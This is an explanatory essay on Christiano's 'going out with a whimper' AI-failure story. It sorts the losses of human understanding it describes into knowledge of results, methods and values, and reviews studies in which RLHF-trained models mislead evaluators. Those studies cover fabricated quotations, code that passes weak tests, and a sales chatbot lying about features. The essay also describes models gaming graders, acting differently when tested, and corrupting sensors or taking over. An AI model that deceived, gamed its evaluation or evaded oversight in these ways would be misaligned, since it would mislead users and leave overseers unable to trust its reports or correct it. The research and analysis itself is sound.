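# Three kinds of human understanding in the "going out with a whimper" story of AI failure

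## The 2019 story and three meanings of losing understanding

"Going out with a whimper" is a scenario in which advanced artificial intelligence goes wrong slowly, without a machine revolt or a sudden disaster. It comes from Paul Christiano's 2019 forum post *What failure looks like*. Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, imagined people handing more and more of society's decisions to AI systems that are very good at hitting measurable targets, while those targets drift away from what people care about. Profits rise, complaints to the police fall, and people grow richer for a while, but they also lose the ability to steer their society.

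Christiano described two AI failures that he thought were more likely than the stock image of catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Part I of his post, the slow-failure story, ends with the whimper. In Part II, which ends with a bang, training produces systems that seek to expand their own influence, and many of them stop behaving as intended during a crisis. He added that none of these concerns was new.

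It is not entirely clear what people stop understanding in the slow-failure story. At different points, Christiano describes people who cannot see what is happening, people who cannot follow how things get done, and people who need help working out what they want. These are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others. For example, city officials can have excellent crime statistics and still not know why crime is falling.

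### The story in five steps

1. Trial and error favours goals that people can measure soon. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever leads to the vote. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is another matter. That depends on whether her victory would help bring about a society Bob would want, and no quick test returns the answer.

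2. Machine learning widens the gap. Software can try far more strategies than any campaigner, and can search far larger sets of possible actions. This adds to the pull that measurable goals already have on institutions, and deliberate human thought about the future loses ground by comparison.

3. The measures come apart from what they stood for. People want companies to deliver value to customers, and they measure it by profit. Eventually the most profitable course is mostly to manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal. Investors try to use their gains to change the world, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have. Laws that look helpful win out over laws that help.

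4. Repairs become too hard for human reasoning. For a while people notice the trouble, choose better measures and forbid the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex they can no longer do this unaided, so they turn the repair work over to trial and error too, and it also aims at something measurable, perhaps over a longer period. In the end, large attempts at reform run into the combined push of millions of optimising systems.

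5. People lose influence over society's trajectory. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Popular movements for reform are badly aimed, and a state that slows down soon falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided, partly because people really are getting richer. By the time humanity spreads to the stars, the values people hold today are one force among many, and a fairly weak one.

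In the comments on Christiano's post, Zvi wondered whether it described a future catastrophe or current events, and Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI would worsen the existing tendency of human organisations to pursue what they can measure. Christiano replied that machine learning, to a large extent, means trying a bunch of things and doing more of what works. He granted that AI need not be biased towards what is easy to measure. Step 2 is therefore a forecast about one family of techniques, and it would be wrong if engineers learned to train systems equally well on goals that nobody can score.

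The story departs from ordinary experience in step 4. Grue_Slinky (2019), in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, recalls the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems and then tried it on his own diet. The computer's first answer was 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. Grue_Slinky thinks new tools usually follow this pattern, in which people apply them too widely, notice, and stop. This fits the early part of step 4. But Dantzig's errors were obvious, and he was free to ignore the computer. The later part of step 4 requires errors that are harder to spot, made by systems that already act on the world.

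### Intent alignment, proxies and outcome-based training

Christiano presents both parts of the post as an account of what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its users want. Intent alignment doesn't require competence or follow from it, so an aligned assistant may still book the wrong flight by mistake. Economists have long studied a similar problem between employers and the people they hire. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, describe the shared question as how to get agents to try to do what we want.

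Tying the story to intent alignment excludes some disasters. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai described groups of people who settle the universe with the help of their AIs and each build a utopia that turns out to be terrible. Christiano classed this as a different problem because the AIs may be doing exactly what their users ask. He said the same of AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane. Wei Dai objected that the propaganda case looked like an extreme case of getting what you can measure. The objection has some merit, because manipulation appears throughout Part I.

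A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about. Christiano's examples include reported crime in place of actual crime, reported life satisfaction in place of a good life, a feeling of certainty in place of knowledge, and wealth on paper in place of control over resources. A proxy can work quite well until people start aiming at it, and then it becomes a worse measure. This rule of thumb is called Goodhart's law, and at least one commenter, niplav, thought Part I needed a link to it.

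Outcome-based training is the machine-learning version of optimising a proxy. The trainer repeatedly lets a system act, scores the measured result, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody judges how the system chose its actions, and the procedure works just as well when nobody is able to.

The systems Christiano had in mind in Part I may have a detailed understanding of the world and of what they are doing. People are the ones who proceed by trial and error, because they select systems by their scores without knowing what goes on inside. Christiano explained this to a critic who had read Part I as a story about narrow AI, meaning programs without general reasoning that pursue simple metrics in a single domain. He said he had not distinguished between narrow and general AI. The critic then added a note saying the narrow-AI reading was apparently not intended,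 and no longer fully endorsed the objections based on it.

### Results, methods and values

Three kinds of knowledge are at stake.

Knowledge of results means knowing the true state of the world, including what AI systems have caused. Someone who has it can tell whether burglaries rose last year, even if the official figures are wrong.

Knowledge of methods means knowing how AI systems reach their results and why their actions work. Someone can cross a bridge safely a hundred times without being able to explain, as an engineer could, why it stands.

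Knowledge of values means knowing what one wants, or what one would want after an idealised process of thinking it over. Philosophers often call the latter a person's preferences on reflection.

Christiano does not separate the three, and his phrases scatter across them.

| Phrase in the 2019 post | Kind of knowledge | What people would fail to know |
|---|---|---|
| "why it will yield good outcomes" | Methods | The reason an action works |
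| "the incomprehensible system" | Methods | How the automated economy arrives at what it does |
| "a false sense of security" | Results | How safe they are |
| "hiding information about law enforcement failures" | Results | What the police failed to prevent |
| "thinking they've had an impact" | Results | Whether the investors' money changed anything |
| "the kind of society he wants" | Values | What Bob would choose if he thought it through |
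| "where the world is going and what's important" | Results and values | What is happening, and what deserves attention |
| "whether the current state of affairs is good or bad" | Results or values | The facts, or the standard for judging them |

The story has the most vivid phrases about results, nearly all of them in its list of proxies that diverge from the goals they stand for. Christiano discusses methods when he explains why trial and error has limits and why reform fails. He discusses values mainly through the example of Bob and the contrast between reported satisfaction and a good life. Counting phrases can't show which loss matters most, but it helps explain how careful readers could interpret the story differently.

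Several of the phrases are hard to sort. "Why it will yield good outcomes" belongs with methods because Christiano is contrasting understanding with blind trial and error, but knowing why an action yields *good* outcomes also requires a little knowledge of values. The phrase about "where the world is going and what's important" describes the persuasive narratives that legislation might come to rely on. A false account of where the world is going damages knowledge of results, while one of what is important affects values.

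The doubt among "intellectual elites" in step 5 is harder still. They may disagree about whether things are going well because they lack the facts, or they may have the facts and be unsure how to judge them. Christiano's next sentences support both readings. He notes that people are getting richer, which anyone can check. Then he imagines arguments about whether the long-term purposes of AI systems are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. To settle those arguments, the elites would have to know what the systems' purposes are, which is partly a matter of methods, and also which purposes they themselves prefer.

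One of Christiano's replies in the comments blurs a different distinction. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, had pressed him on whether the story ends with robot armies. Christiano answered that developers could probably avoid overt killing, for instance by having systems do whatever they predict will lead to videos that human raters find acceptable. He wrote that those videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and that to see the deep problem, people would have to engage with complicated facts beyond human comprehension.

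This is a loss of knowledge of results, since the facts concern the state of the world. It differs from the case of a police force that hides its failures, because anyone told about a concealed burglary would understand it. People could miss the facts in Christiano's reply even if nobody hid them, much as they miss the workings of a system too complex to follow. Concealment is the more familiar worry, and he gives it more space in the longer story he published in 2021.

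### One police department, three ways to lose track

In a hypothetical city, an AI system is in charge of the police. It assigns patrols, designs the forms residents use to report crimes, and writes the department's public messages. Its engineers trained it by rewarding a low count of reported crimes and a high score on a survey that asks residents how safe they feel.

Suppose first that the system makes the report form thirty pages long and residents give up filling it in. The city council discovers this, so it can completely explain the fall in reported crime. It also knows that it wants fewer burglaries and assaults. But it has no other source of figures, so it cannot tell whether burglaries went up or down last year. The council has lost its knowledge of results, though it still has its knowledge of methods and values.

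Now suppose that crime really does fall, as the council hoped. Hospitals treat fewer stab wounds, insurers pay out on fewer break-ins, and an independent survey of victims also shows a fall. The system achieves this through instructions such as closing a car park at four, sending two officers to a quiet street every Tuesday, and moving the evening shift by twenty minutes. The council can see that the instructions work, but no one can explain why, so the council has lost only its knowledge of methods.

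Finally, suppose that crime has halved and everyone knows how. There are cameras on every corner, and officers stop young men before they have done anything. Ten years ago, most residents said they would never accept such a city. Today they say they like it, after ten years of messages that the system wrote to raise the survey score. They know about the messages too, but they cannot work out whether they would approve of the city after careful thought, so they lack knowledge of values.

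Real departments would lose more than one kind of understanding at once, as Christiano's does. His automated law enforcement creates a false sense of security and hides its failures, which undermines people's knowledge of results. It also coerces and manipulates citizens, which may change their values.

The long form comes from Donald Hobson, who used it in a comment on Christiano's post to make a more hopeful point. Hobson argued that people would quickly realise what the system was doing, and that it would have to be caught and corrected many times before it found a trick nobody noticed. These public failures would slow down the use of such systems. The argument has some merit, because each correction gives people a warning and some practice. But each correction also removes a trick that people could see and leaves in place any that they could not, so a long run of successful patches is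 weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### What the ending claims

Christiano ends Part I with people losing any real ability to influence their society's trajectory. He does not describe how they live by then, and readers have made opposite assumptions about it.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) interpreted Christiano as fearing that AI systems will take such large agency rents, and serve people so badly, that people end up "apocalypse level worse off". In economics, an agent is someone hired to act for somebody else, and agency rents are the extra gains that agents can earn because the people they work for cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported this fear.

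Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pictured a much gentler outcome in the discussion under Grue_Slinky's critique. In his version, everyone alive leads a great life and the world is better than the present from moment to moment, but people have little control over the future. They never get to decide how the resources of the wider universe are used, so more than 99 per cent of the future's potential value is lost. Shah had described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They imagined daily life becoming worse than it is now, though not as bad as the sudden breakdown in Part II, and they found the story convincing on that reading.

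A reply in the same thread sided with Shah by quoting Christiano, as reported by Carlier and Davidson. They had asked him whether Hanson was right about the rents, and he said no. AI would probably still raise people's absolute wealth, much as a rising China makes Americans better off in absolute terms. But "we care about our fraction of influence over the future", he said, and not only about wealth in the short term. He compared people to a sole superpower that now has a competitor. They would be worse off in absolute terms only if there were a conflict, either a war or a race for scarce resources.

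So the author's own gloss favours the gentler reading, but the 2019 text supports it less. Extortion, theft and the coercion of citizens do not sound like great lives, and "People really will be getting richer for a while" suggests that at some point they stop. Carlier and Davidson admit in a footnote that they first read Part I as a story in which things get worse, and that Ben Garfinkel, who also works on AI risk, seemed to have read it the same way. Garfinkel objected that societies have relied on more proxies and optimised them harder ever since the industrial revolution, yet life has kept improving. That is a reasonable reply to a story about falling living standards, but not to one about a falling share of influence, because the share can shrink while everyone gets richer.

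Carlier and Davidson were not sure why the share should matter. They guessed that it matters because resources are finite, so one party's influence comes at another's expense. Someone who cares only about the lives of people alive today could find Shah's version of the ending quite acceptable.

Garfinkel also questions the phrase "humanity losing control of its future". In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that humanity never had control, in a fairly strong sense. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. He suggests three more precise worries instead. Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Humanity might also miss a rare chance to take control by coordinating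 well and then fixing some things in place.

Shah's picture fits the missed chance, while the people he spoke to seem to have had something closer to dissatisfaction in mind. Christiano's wording requires less than full human control. He writes that human thinking and talking about the future is now a powerful force that can steer its course, and that it will become a weak one. Both readings share the claim that this force will weaken, which holds whether people are comfortable or miserable when it happens.

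Part I contains little explanation of why the decline it describes could not be reversed. Christiano conceded to Shulman that Part I is misleading about where things end up, especially in its last sentence, which is about spreading through the stars. He expected the slow phase to be short in calendar time, with a robot takeover following perhaps a year or so later. He had focused on the slow phase because he thought it included the last moments when anyone could still act. In a later remark, which another commenter copied under the post, he wrote that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in. On that view, the decline becomes permanent mainly because misaligned AI systems stop people from taking back their influence.

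## The view that people no longer know the true state of the world

The most natural reading of the slow-failure story is that people are wrong about what is happening. In three of Christiano's four examples of proxies diverging from their goals, someone ends up with a false picture of the world: investors whose advisers deceive them, residents whose police hide their failures, and voters whose lawmakers succeed by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems".

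Suppose one of the investors is paying for malaria nets. She still wants fewer children to die, and she doesn't need to know how the charity routes its lorries, but she doesn't know whether the nets arrived. If she found out that they hadn't, she would dismiss her advisers and give the money to somebody else. The residents could likewise remove their police chief, and the voters could remove their government. Markets, elections and courts correct mistakes that somebody has noticed. On this view, they all survive in the slow-failure story but stop working because people no longer get true reports.

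Other parts of the 2019 post fit this reading. Christiano blames the ending on "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception" that human reasoning can no longer match. Even the prosperity is suspect, because one of the automated economy's goals is to appear prosperous. In Part II, he writes that any attempt to suppress power-seeking systems depends on knowing something that those systems do not.

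### The 2021 story, stage by stage

In April 2021 Christiano published a longer story of AI failure, which makes the case better than the 2019 post does because it spells out the order in which people lose track of things. It was not his main forecast. He made the alignment problem somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, and he put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also assumed that every AI system keeps pursuing what it was trained to pursue, outcomes that people will judge to be good in hindsight, and that none picked up other goals in training. Christiano thought this was one of the least realistic parts of the story, but it let him isolate what goes wrong when AI systems faithfully aim at looking good.

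The story begins with an economic boom in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses and shipping, and automated funds pay for solar farms and chip plants. People can follow all this at first. Then the designs get too complicated, and nobody can say why one robot is better than another or whether an argument for an investment is sound. Since people no longer understand the methods, they sensibly judge the results instead. Shareholders get their dividends, customers like the products, and American cities come through elaborate war games unharmed.

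Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it has no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything look fine. People discover these failures and train against them. If a fraud comes to light months later, the system responsible receives a large penalty, so its successors learn to avoid anything that will look bad next year.

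People then build better instruments. They audit the auditors, add satellites, and put cameras in the auditors' offices. They have AI systems predict the readings of many sensors, so that tampering with one of them stands out. This works for a long time. When untraceable drones begin to threaten cities, new regulations and surveillance deal with the problem. Hardly anyone understands the regulations, but everyone can see that the cities are safe. People likewise judge international treaties by whether anyone is dying. One reader asked how they could tell, since he already had to rely on his news sources, and in the last part of the story people can no longer tell.

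By then machines have built the sensors and communication lines and maintain the systems of accountability, with the sole aim that nobody ever reports a problem. To find out whether a factory is making "widgets or weapons", people can only ask another AI system, which has also learned in training to avoid trouble. Inspectors who take the factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components that they can't identify. Automated watchdogs could once explain why a particular danger was real, but now people can train one auditor to reassure them and another to alarm them, and each will do so whatever the facts are. Finally the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the records with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

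People's values hardly change in the story. They still want safety, good homes and some say in what happens next. In the comments, Wei Dai asked what kept rival factions from driving everyone insane with AI-written propaganda. Christiano answered that the AI systems in the story still protect most people from hostile messages, and that he imagined people putting off the hard moral questions until the upheaval was over. He therefore assumed that values would stay largely stable. This lets the story show clearly how people could lose knowledge of results while keeping their values, but it gives no reason to think that values would survive so well in reality.

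The timing is the best argument for the results reading. People stop understanding the methods early on, yet for years afterwards they are healthier and happier "in every way they can measure". The disaster comes only once the measurements fail. Someone who holds this reading can accept that people lost track of results *because* they had stopped understanding the methods, and still say that the harm came only when they lost track of results.

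Another commenter asked why no inspector system would report the danger, since it could presumably earn a reward for that. Christiano replied that if a machine could demonstrate the danger in terms people understood, people would already have trained machines to do it. The final plan therefore has to be one that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every problem with it. As possible examples, he suggested plans involving tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or interactions among computer systems that no human could work out. In such cases, people would need reports that were both honest and understandable.

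### Coarse facts and deep facts

Christiano had discussed some of this two years earlier with Carl Shulman, in the comments on the 2019 post. Shulman was not satisfied with the forecast that videos of the world would "still look fine" while the real problems lay in facts humans could not comprehend. A video can look fine because the street is peaceful or because someone has tampered with the camera, and Christiano himself had described an AI system that would do the tampering.

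In that system, a model learns to predict what its sensors will record after any series of actions. People score the predicted recordings, and the system carries out the actions with the best predicted scores. Christiano had written that the gap between a world that looks appealing on screen and one that is good would grow. Sensor inputs are far less constrained than the world itself, so faking the picture will often be easier than improving the world. The system might work with an outside hacker who corrupts the camera, and people reviewing its actions would have little chance of spotting the plan. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build such a system.

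Christiano said his story did not depend on that. He thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected that they would typically still have solved enough of it to prevent the most overt failures, such as corrupted sensors and killing, at least for what would feel like a long time. Most ways of corrupting a camera involve intermediate steps that leave hints, and a weaker AI system could recognise these and give the plan a low score. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

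The exchange suggests a distinction between coarse facts and deep facts. Coarse facts are those a person can check by looking, such as whether people are dying, whether there is food in the shops, and whether the pension arrived. Deep facts concern who controls what and where things are heading. In the failure that Christiano thought most likely, people lose their influence even though the coarse facts are fairly good and people are right about them for most of the decline.

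On the results reading, the ending therefore requires that people not see the deep facts, but nobody has to conceal the coarse ones. If people could see control passing to machines as plainly as they can see a bombed street, they would have a reason to act while they still could. The objection that people would notice their lives getting worse applies to coarse facts, so it has little force against a decline in which those facts stay good.

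This is a little awkward for the results reading, because the most memorable examples in the 2019 post are about coarse facts. A police force that hides burglaries makes people wrong about burglaries, which does some harm but wouldn't by itself cause humanity to lose its future. A passage near the end of Part II fits the ending better. In it, military leaders issue an order to an automated army and find that the army ignores it. Every report they received up to that day could have been accurate, but no camera could have shown them who controlled the army, because that depended on how the army would respond to an unwelcome order.

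Knowing what an army would do may not count as knowledge of results, since the answer depends on how the army's software makes decisions, which sounds more like knowledge of methods. Still, people often establish such facts without understanding the workings. A customer can learn that the bank has frozen her account by trying to withdraw money, without knowing anything about the bank's computers. But some trials are too dangerous to run. A government may not be able to risk switching off its automated defences to find out whether it still can.

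Shulman doubted that people would long have good information about coarse facts but bad information about deep ones. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, they would keep losing power until they had almost none. The commenter SoerenMind replied that half-aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. Using AI this way would work if people could check its solutions, but then supervising AI would have been relatively easy all along.

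### What Dantzig could see

Shulman's optimism depends on people being able to recognise a bad answer from a machine, and so does the argument from George Dantzig's diet. Dantzig had told his wife to serve him whatever the computer recommended, but he saw what was wrong with the vinegar before anyone had cooked anything. Grue_Slinky assumes that whoever asks for a result can likewise see when it is bad. If the computer had instead produced a pleasant and varied menu that would damage his kidneys over twenty years, Dantzig would have eaten it.

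The people who replied to Grue_Slinky mostly disputed the comparison. Rohin Shah thought the slow-failure story applied only once AI was responsible for a very large share of the economy, which he imagined as more than 90 per cent, and there is little historical precedent for that. Another commenter pointed out that the early algorithms gave advice that people could ignore, so testing their limits carried almost no risk. A modern system that learns by trial and error has to act on some environment before anyone can find out what it does, and its mistakes are harder to notice than a vat of vinegar.

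The same commenter offered a rival precedent from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued that social media algorithms rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making users more extreme and therefore more predictable. If he is right, one of the first learning systems to have real influence over people did harm before its makers noticed. But Russell also said that the algorithm had destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy, which is hard to take literally, and the quotation comes with a note that Facebook had changed its practice some time before. The example is also as much about altered preferences as about false beliefs.

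Grue_Slinky also objected that by the end of the 2010s there was no particular evidence of the story coming true, although machine learning was already widely used. Shah answered that AI still had very little economic impact, and that worries about biased algorithms were a sign of the problem, since nobody can measure fairness directly. The bias example supports the story less than it seems to, because people did notice the bias, much as Dantzig noticed the vinegar. A system that learned to get past the people checking it would be better evidence, and since 2024 several research teams have tried to produce such a case in the laboratory.

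### Experiments on misled evaluators

Most of these experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People rate a chatbot's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the trainers adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If people sometimes rate wrong answers highly, the chatbot may learn to give wrong answers of that kind.

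*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges, and cited Christiano's 2019 post for the worry that RLHF might deceive people into believing they are in control. The researchers knew the right answers for both tasks they used. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelance site Upwork judged the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programming task. The judges had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was, and they earned more for correct decisions. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

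RLHF barely made the models more correct, but the judges approved of the models' work more often and made more mistakes in evaluating it. A false positive here is a wrong answer that a judge accepts as right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
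| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The judges put effort into checking the answers. On the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model made up statistics and quotations that the judges found convincing, and it argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, and its faulty programs still passed the few tests that a judge would think to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

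For a while this looked like a laboratory version of Christiano's story. Then *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model had not seen the passage at all. Training under these conditions can't teach a model to answer correctly, so the model may learn to sound convincing instead. The paper also tried to reproduce the reading experiment, and its trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

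Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the misleading pattern disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy fell to about chance but the pattern did not return, so the short passages cannot have been the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. They also accept the general claim that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

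The forum version includes a reply from Wen's team, who stood by their claim. They said that cutting inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check long documents either. The reading experiment is now weak evidence about how companies ordinarily train chatbots, but it does match Christiano's story in having a judge who cannot check the facts. It differs in that the systems in his story know the facts their judges lack, while Wen's reading model mostly did not.

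*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to his set-up. A chatbot advised a shopper, played by a larger language model, who was choosing among three products. Only the chatbot could see the full table of product features, so the shopper had to ask about them. When the shopper rated the service straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell, until the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models on offer had 8K resolution, when none did.

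Liang and colleagues explain the result with two quantities. In simplified form:

- rating given now ≈ the average of *U*(*s*), with *s* drawn from *b*
- rating given in hindsight ≈ the average of *U*(*s*), with *s* drawn from *P*

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as what the television can really do, and *U* is how much that state is worth to the shopper. The shopper's beliefs at the end of the conversation are *b*, and *P* is a forecast from a model that doesn't use what the chatbot said. The chatbot can raise the first quantity by making *b* more optimistic, but it can't change *P* this way. When the team showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, both satisfaction and the real value of the purchases rose. In a separate study with human participants, chatbots trained this way also improved both.

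People make this repair in the 2021 story when they penalise a financial adviser for a fraud that surfaces months later. It works in the experiment, and for a long time in the story. It depends on the truth eventually reaching the rater in a form she can recognise. For example, a shopper will learn the truth about her television when she plugs it in.

Other studies found similar gaps between approval and truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to above 80 per cent. On a shopping benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and statements that were true but misleading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training made models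 up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they lowered the factual accuracy of what the models said. The most effective methods therefore helped with Christiano's first example of an easy goal, persuading someone, but worked against his example of a hard one, helping them find out what is true.

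People do not reliably catch such errors by reading more closely. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in a model's reasoning for its answers and asked people to look for them. Participants who agreed with the model's answer examined the reasoning less, and they had the most trouble noticing steps that the model had left out. Those who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Similarly, an investor is likely to examine her advisers' reasoning less when they tell her what she already believes.

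Two studies from 2026 replaced the human judge with an AI system, which makes the effect easier to measure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as judge (2026). The judge never saw the official answers and did not change during training, but its verdicts became less accurate because the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge would accept. The reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, and this happened faster with a weaker judge.

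The team then added a critic, which tried to convince the judge that each solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the official answers. In early runs, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time because the judge tended to believe long critiques, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer.

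*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse and an easier way to prevent it. A model trained on its own evaluations improved for a while, then learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Its reasoning became formulaic and unrelated to the problems. Supplying the true answers for 10 per cent of the problems, or even 1 per cent, prevented the collapse.

That is good news for coarse facts, because a society that can check one claim in a hundred for itself may be able to keep its machines honest about many of the rest, and someone will always be able to check such facts in person. Deep facts are harder, because it is unclear where even 1 per cent of the answers would come from. The experimenters could measure deception only because they had an answer key, and nobody has one for whether people could take back control from the automated economy.

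### Christiano's remarks in November 2026

Christiano returned to these themes in the Hinton Lectures, a public series that *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) lists for 9 to 11 November in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This summarises Part I of the 2019 post, except that he now describes the problem as already under way. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. If so, even tests meant to reveal a system's deep tendencies may show only how it behaves when tested.

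He also described a government taking dramatic action to shut down an AI system while the system stirs up confusion and plays people with conflicting goals against each other. A person on the street could not tell whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI. Gibbs quotes him as saying, "It's going to be very unclear what is happening." Everyone can see the coarse fact that there is a crisis, but people don't know the deep fact of who is behind it, which they need to know before they can decide whose side to take.

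This scenario belongs more to Part II than to the slow-failure story, because the AI system deliberately resists control. Its end state is also starker than that of the slow-failure story. In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots", while anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He considered the risk of this happening within three years to be high.

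Christiano still sees some value in better measurement. In an interview published on 16 November, which Patel (2026) summarises in *Paul Christiano*, he said that fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. In his 2021 story, cameras and auditors also help for a while, and people spend most of that time building more of both.

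## The view that people no longer know how AI systems get their results

On another reading of the slow-failure story, the trouble starts when people hand decisions to systems whose workings they cannot follow, well before anyone is deceived. From then on, they have to take the results on trust. When false reports come later, people believe them because nobody understands the systems well enough to tell that the reports are false.

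The best support for this reading is the example of Bob and Alice. Trial and error works for a campaigner who wants Bob's vote because she can make many attempts, soon finds out whether each one worked, and knows exactly what counts as success. Someone who wants to help Bob decide *whether* to vote for Alice has none of these advantages. Bob votes in this election only once. The consequences take years to arrive, and by then they are mixed up with the effects of other events. No score shows whether the resulting society is the one Bob wanted. The helper would therefore get much the same feedback whether the advice was terrible or excellent.

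Bob can still judge advice by the reasons behind it. If a helper tells him that Alice's housing plan will lower rents, he can ask how and check whether the steps make sense. Christiano concludes that people can only do such tasks if they understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. Data still help, he adds, but people need to understand how to learn from them. Suppose rents go up in Alice's first year. The plan may have failed, or builders may have torn down some old flats to build a larger number of new ones. Only someone who knows how the plan is supposed to work can tell which of these happened.

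Even if Bob can leave it to the helper to understand all this, he needs some reason to trust its advice. An AI system that knew more about housing than any person might give him superb advice that he couldn't follow, but he couldn't distinguish it from a bad adviser by its record on questions like this one, because good and bad advisers have similar records. Its record on easier questions, such as which bills will pass, shows that it is clever, but a clever system might be trying to win his vote for Alice. So he needs some idea of how it arrives at its advice, and on the methods reading, people lose that understanding.

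People need the same knowledge to repair a bad proxy. Once the city council discovered the thirty-page crime form, it could order the police to go back to one page. If it had known only that the figures were false, it could have penalised the system for false figures, but the system might have learned to make them harder to check. In the 2019 story, people keep up with such repairs until the work becomes too hard for human reasoning. Christiano told Carl Shulman that common sense would blame the point where everything got out of control, even if there were no robot armies yet. A defender of the methods reading would say that this point comes when people can no longer do the repairs themselves.

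### Computation, reasons and whole industries

"How AI systems get their results" can mean three things. Suppose an AI system running a police force tells officers to close a car park at four. A person may be unable to follow the system's internal computation, the billions of small calculations that turned its data into that instruction. She may be unable to follow the reasons for the plan, such as that thieves meet in the car park before breaking into houses nearby. Or she may be unable to follow the workings of an automated industry, in which thousands of such instructions interact with the decisions of insurers, courts and security firms that also rely on AI.

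A person could have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Nobody can trace the firing of neurons in a police chief's brain, but the chief can give her reasons, and her officers can often tell when those reasons are bad. An inspector might understand every instruction in the city and still not know why the city as a whole was getting safer.

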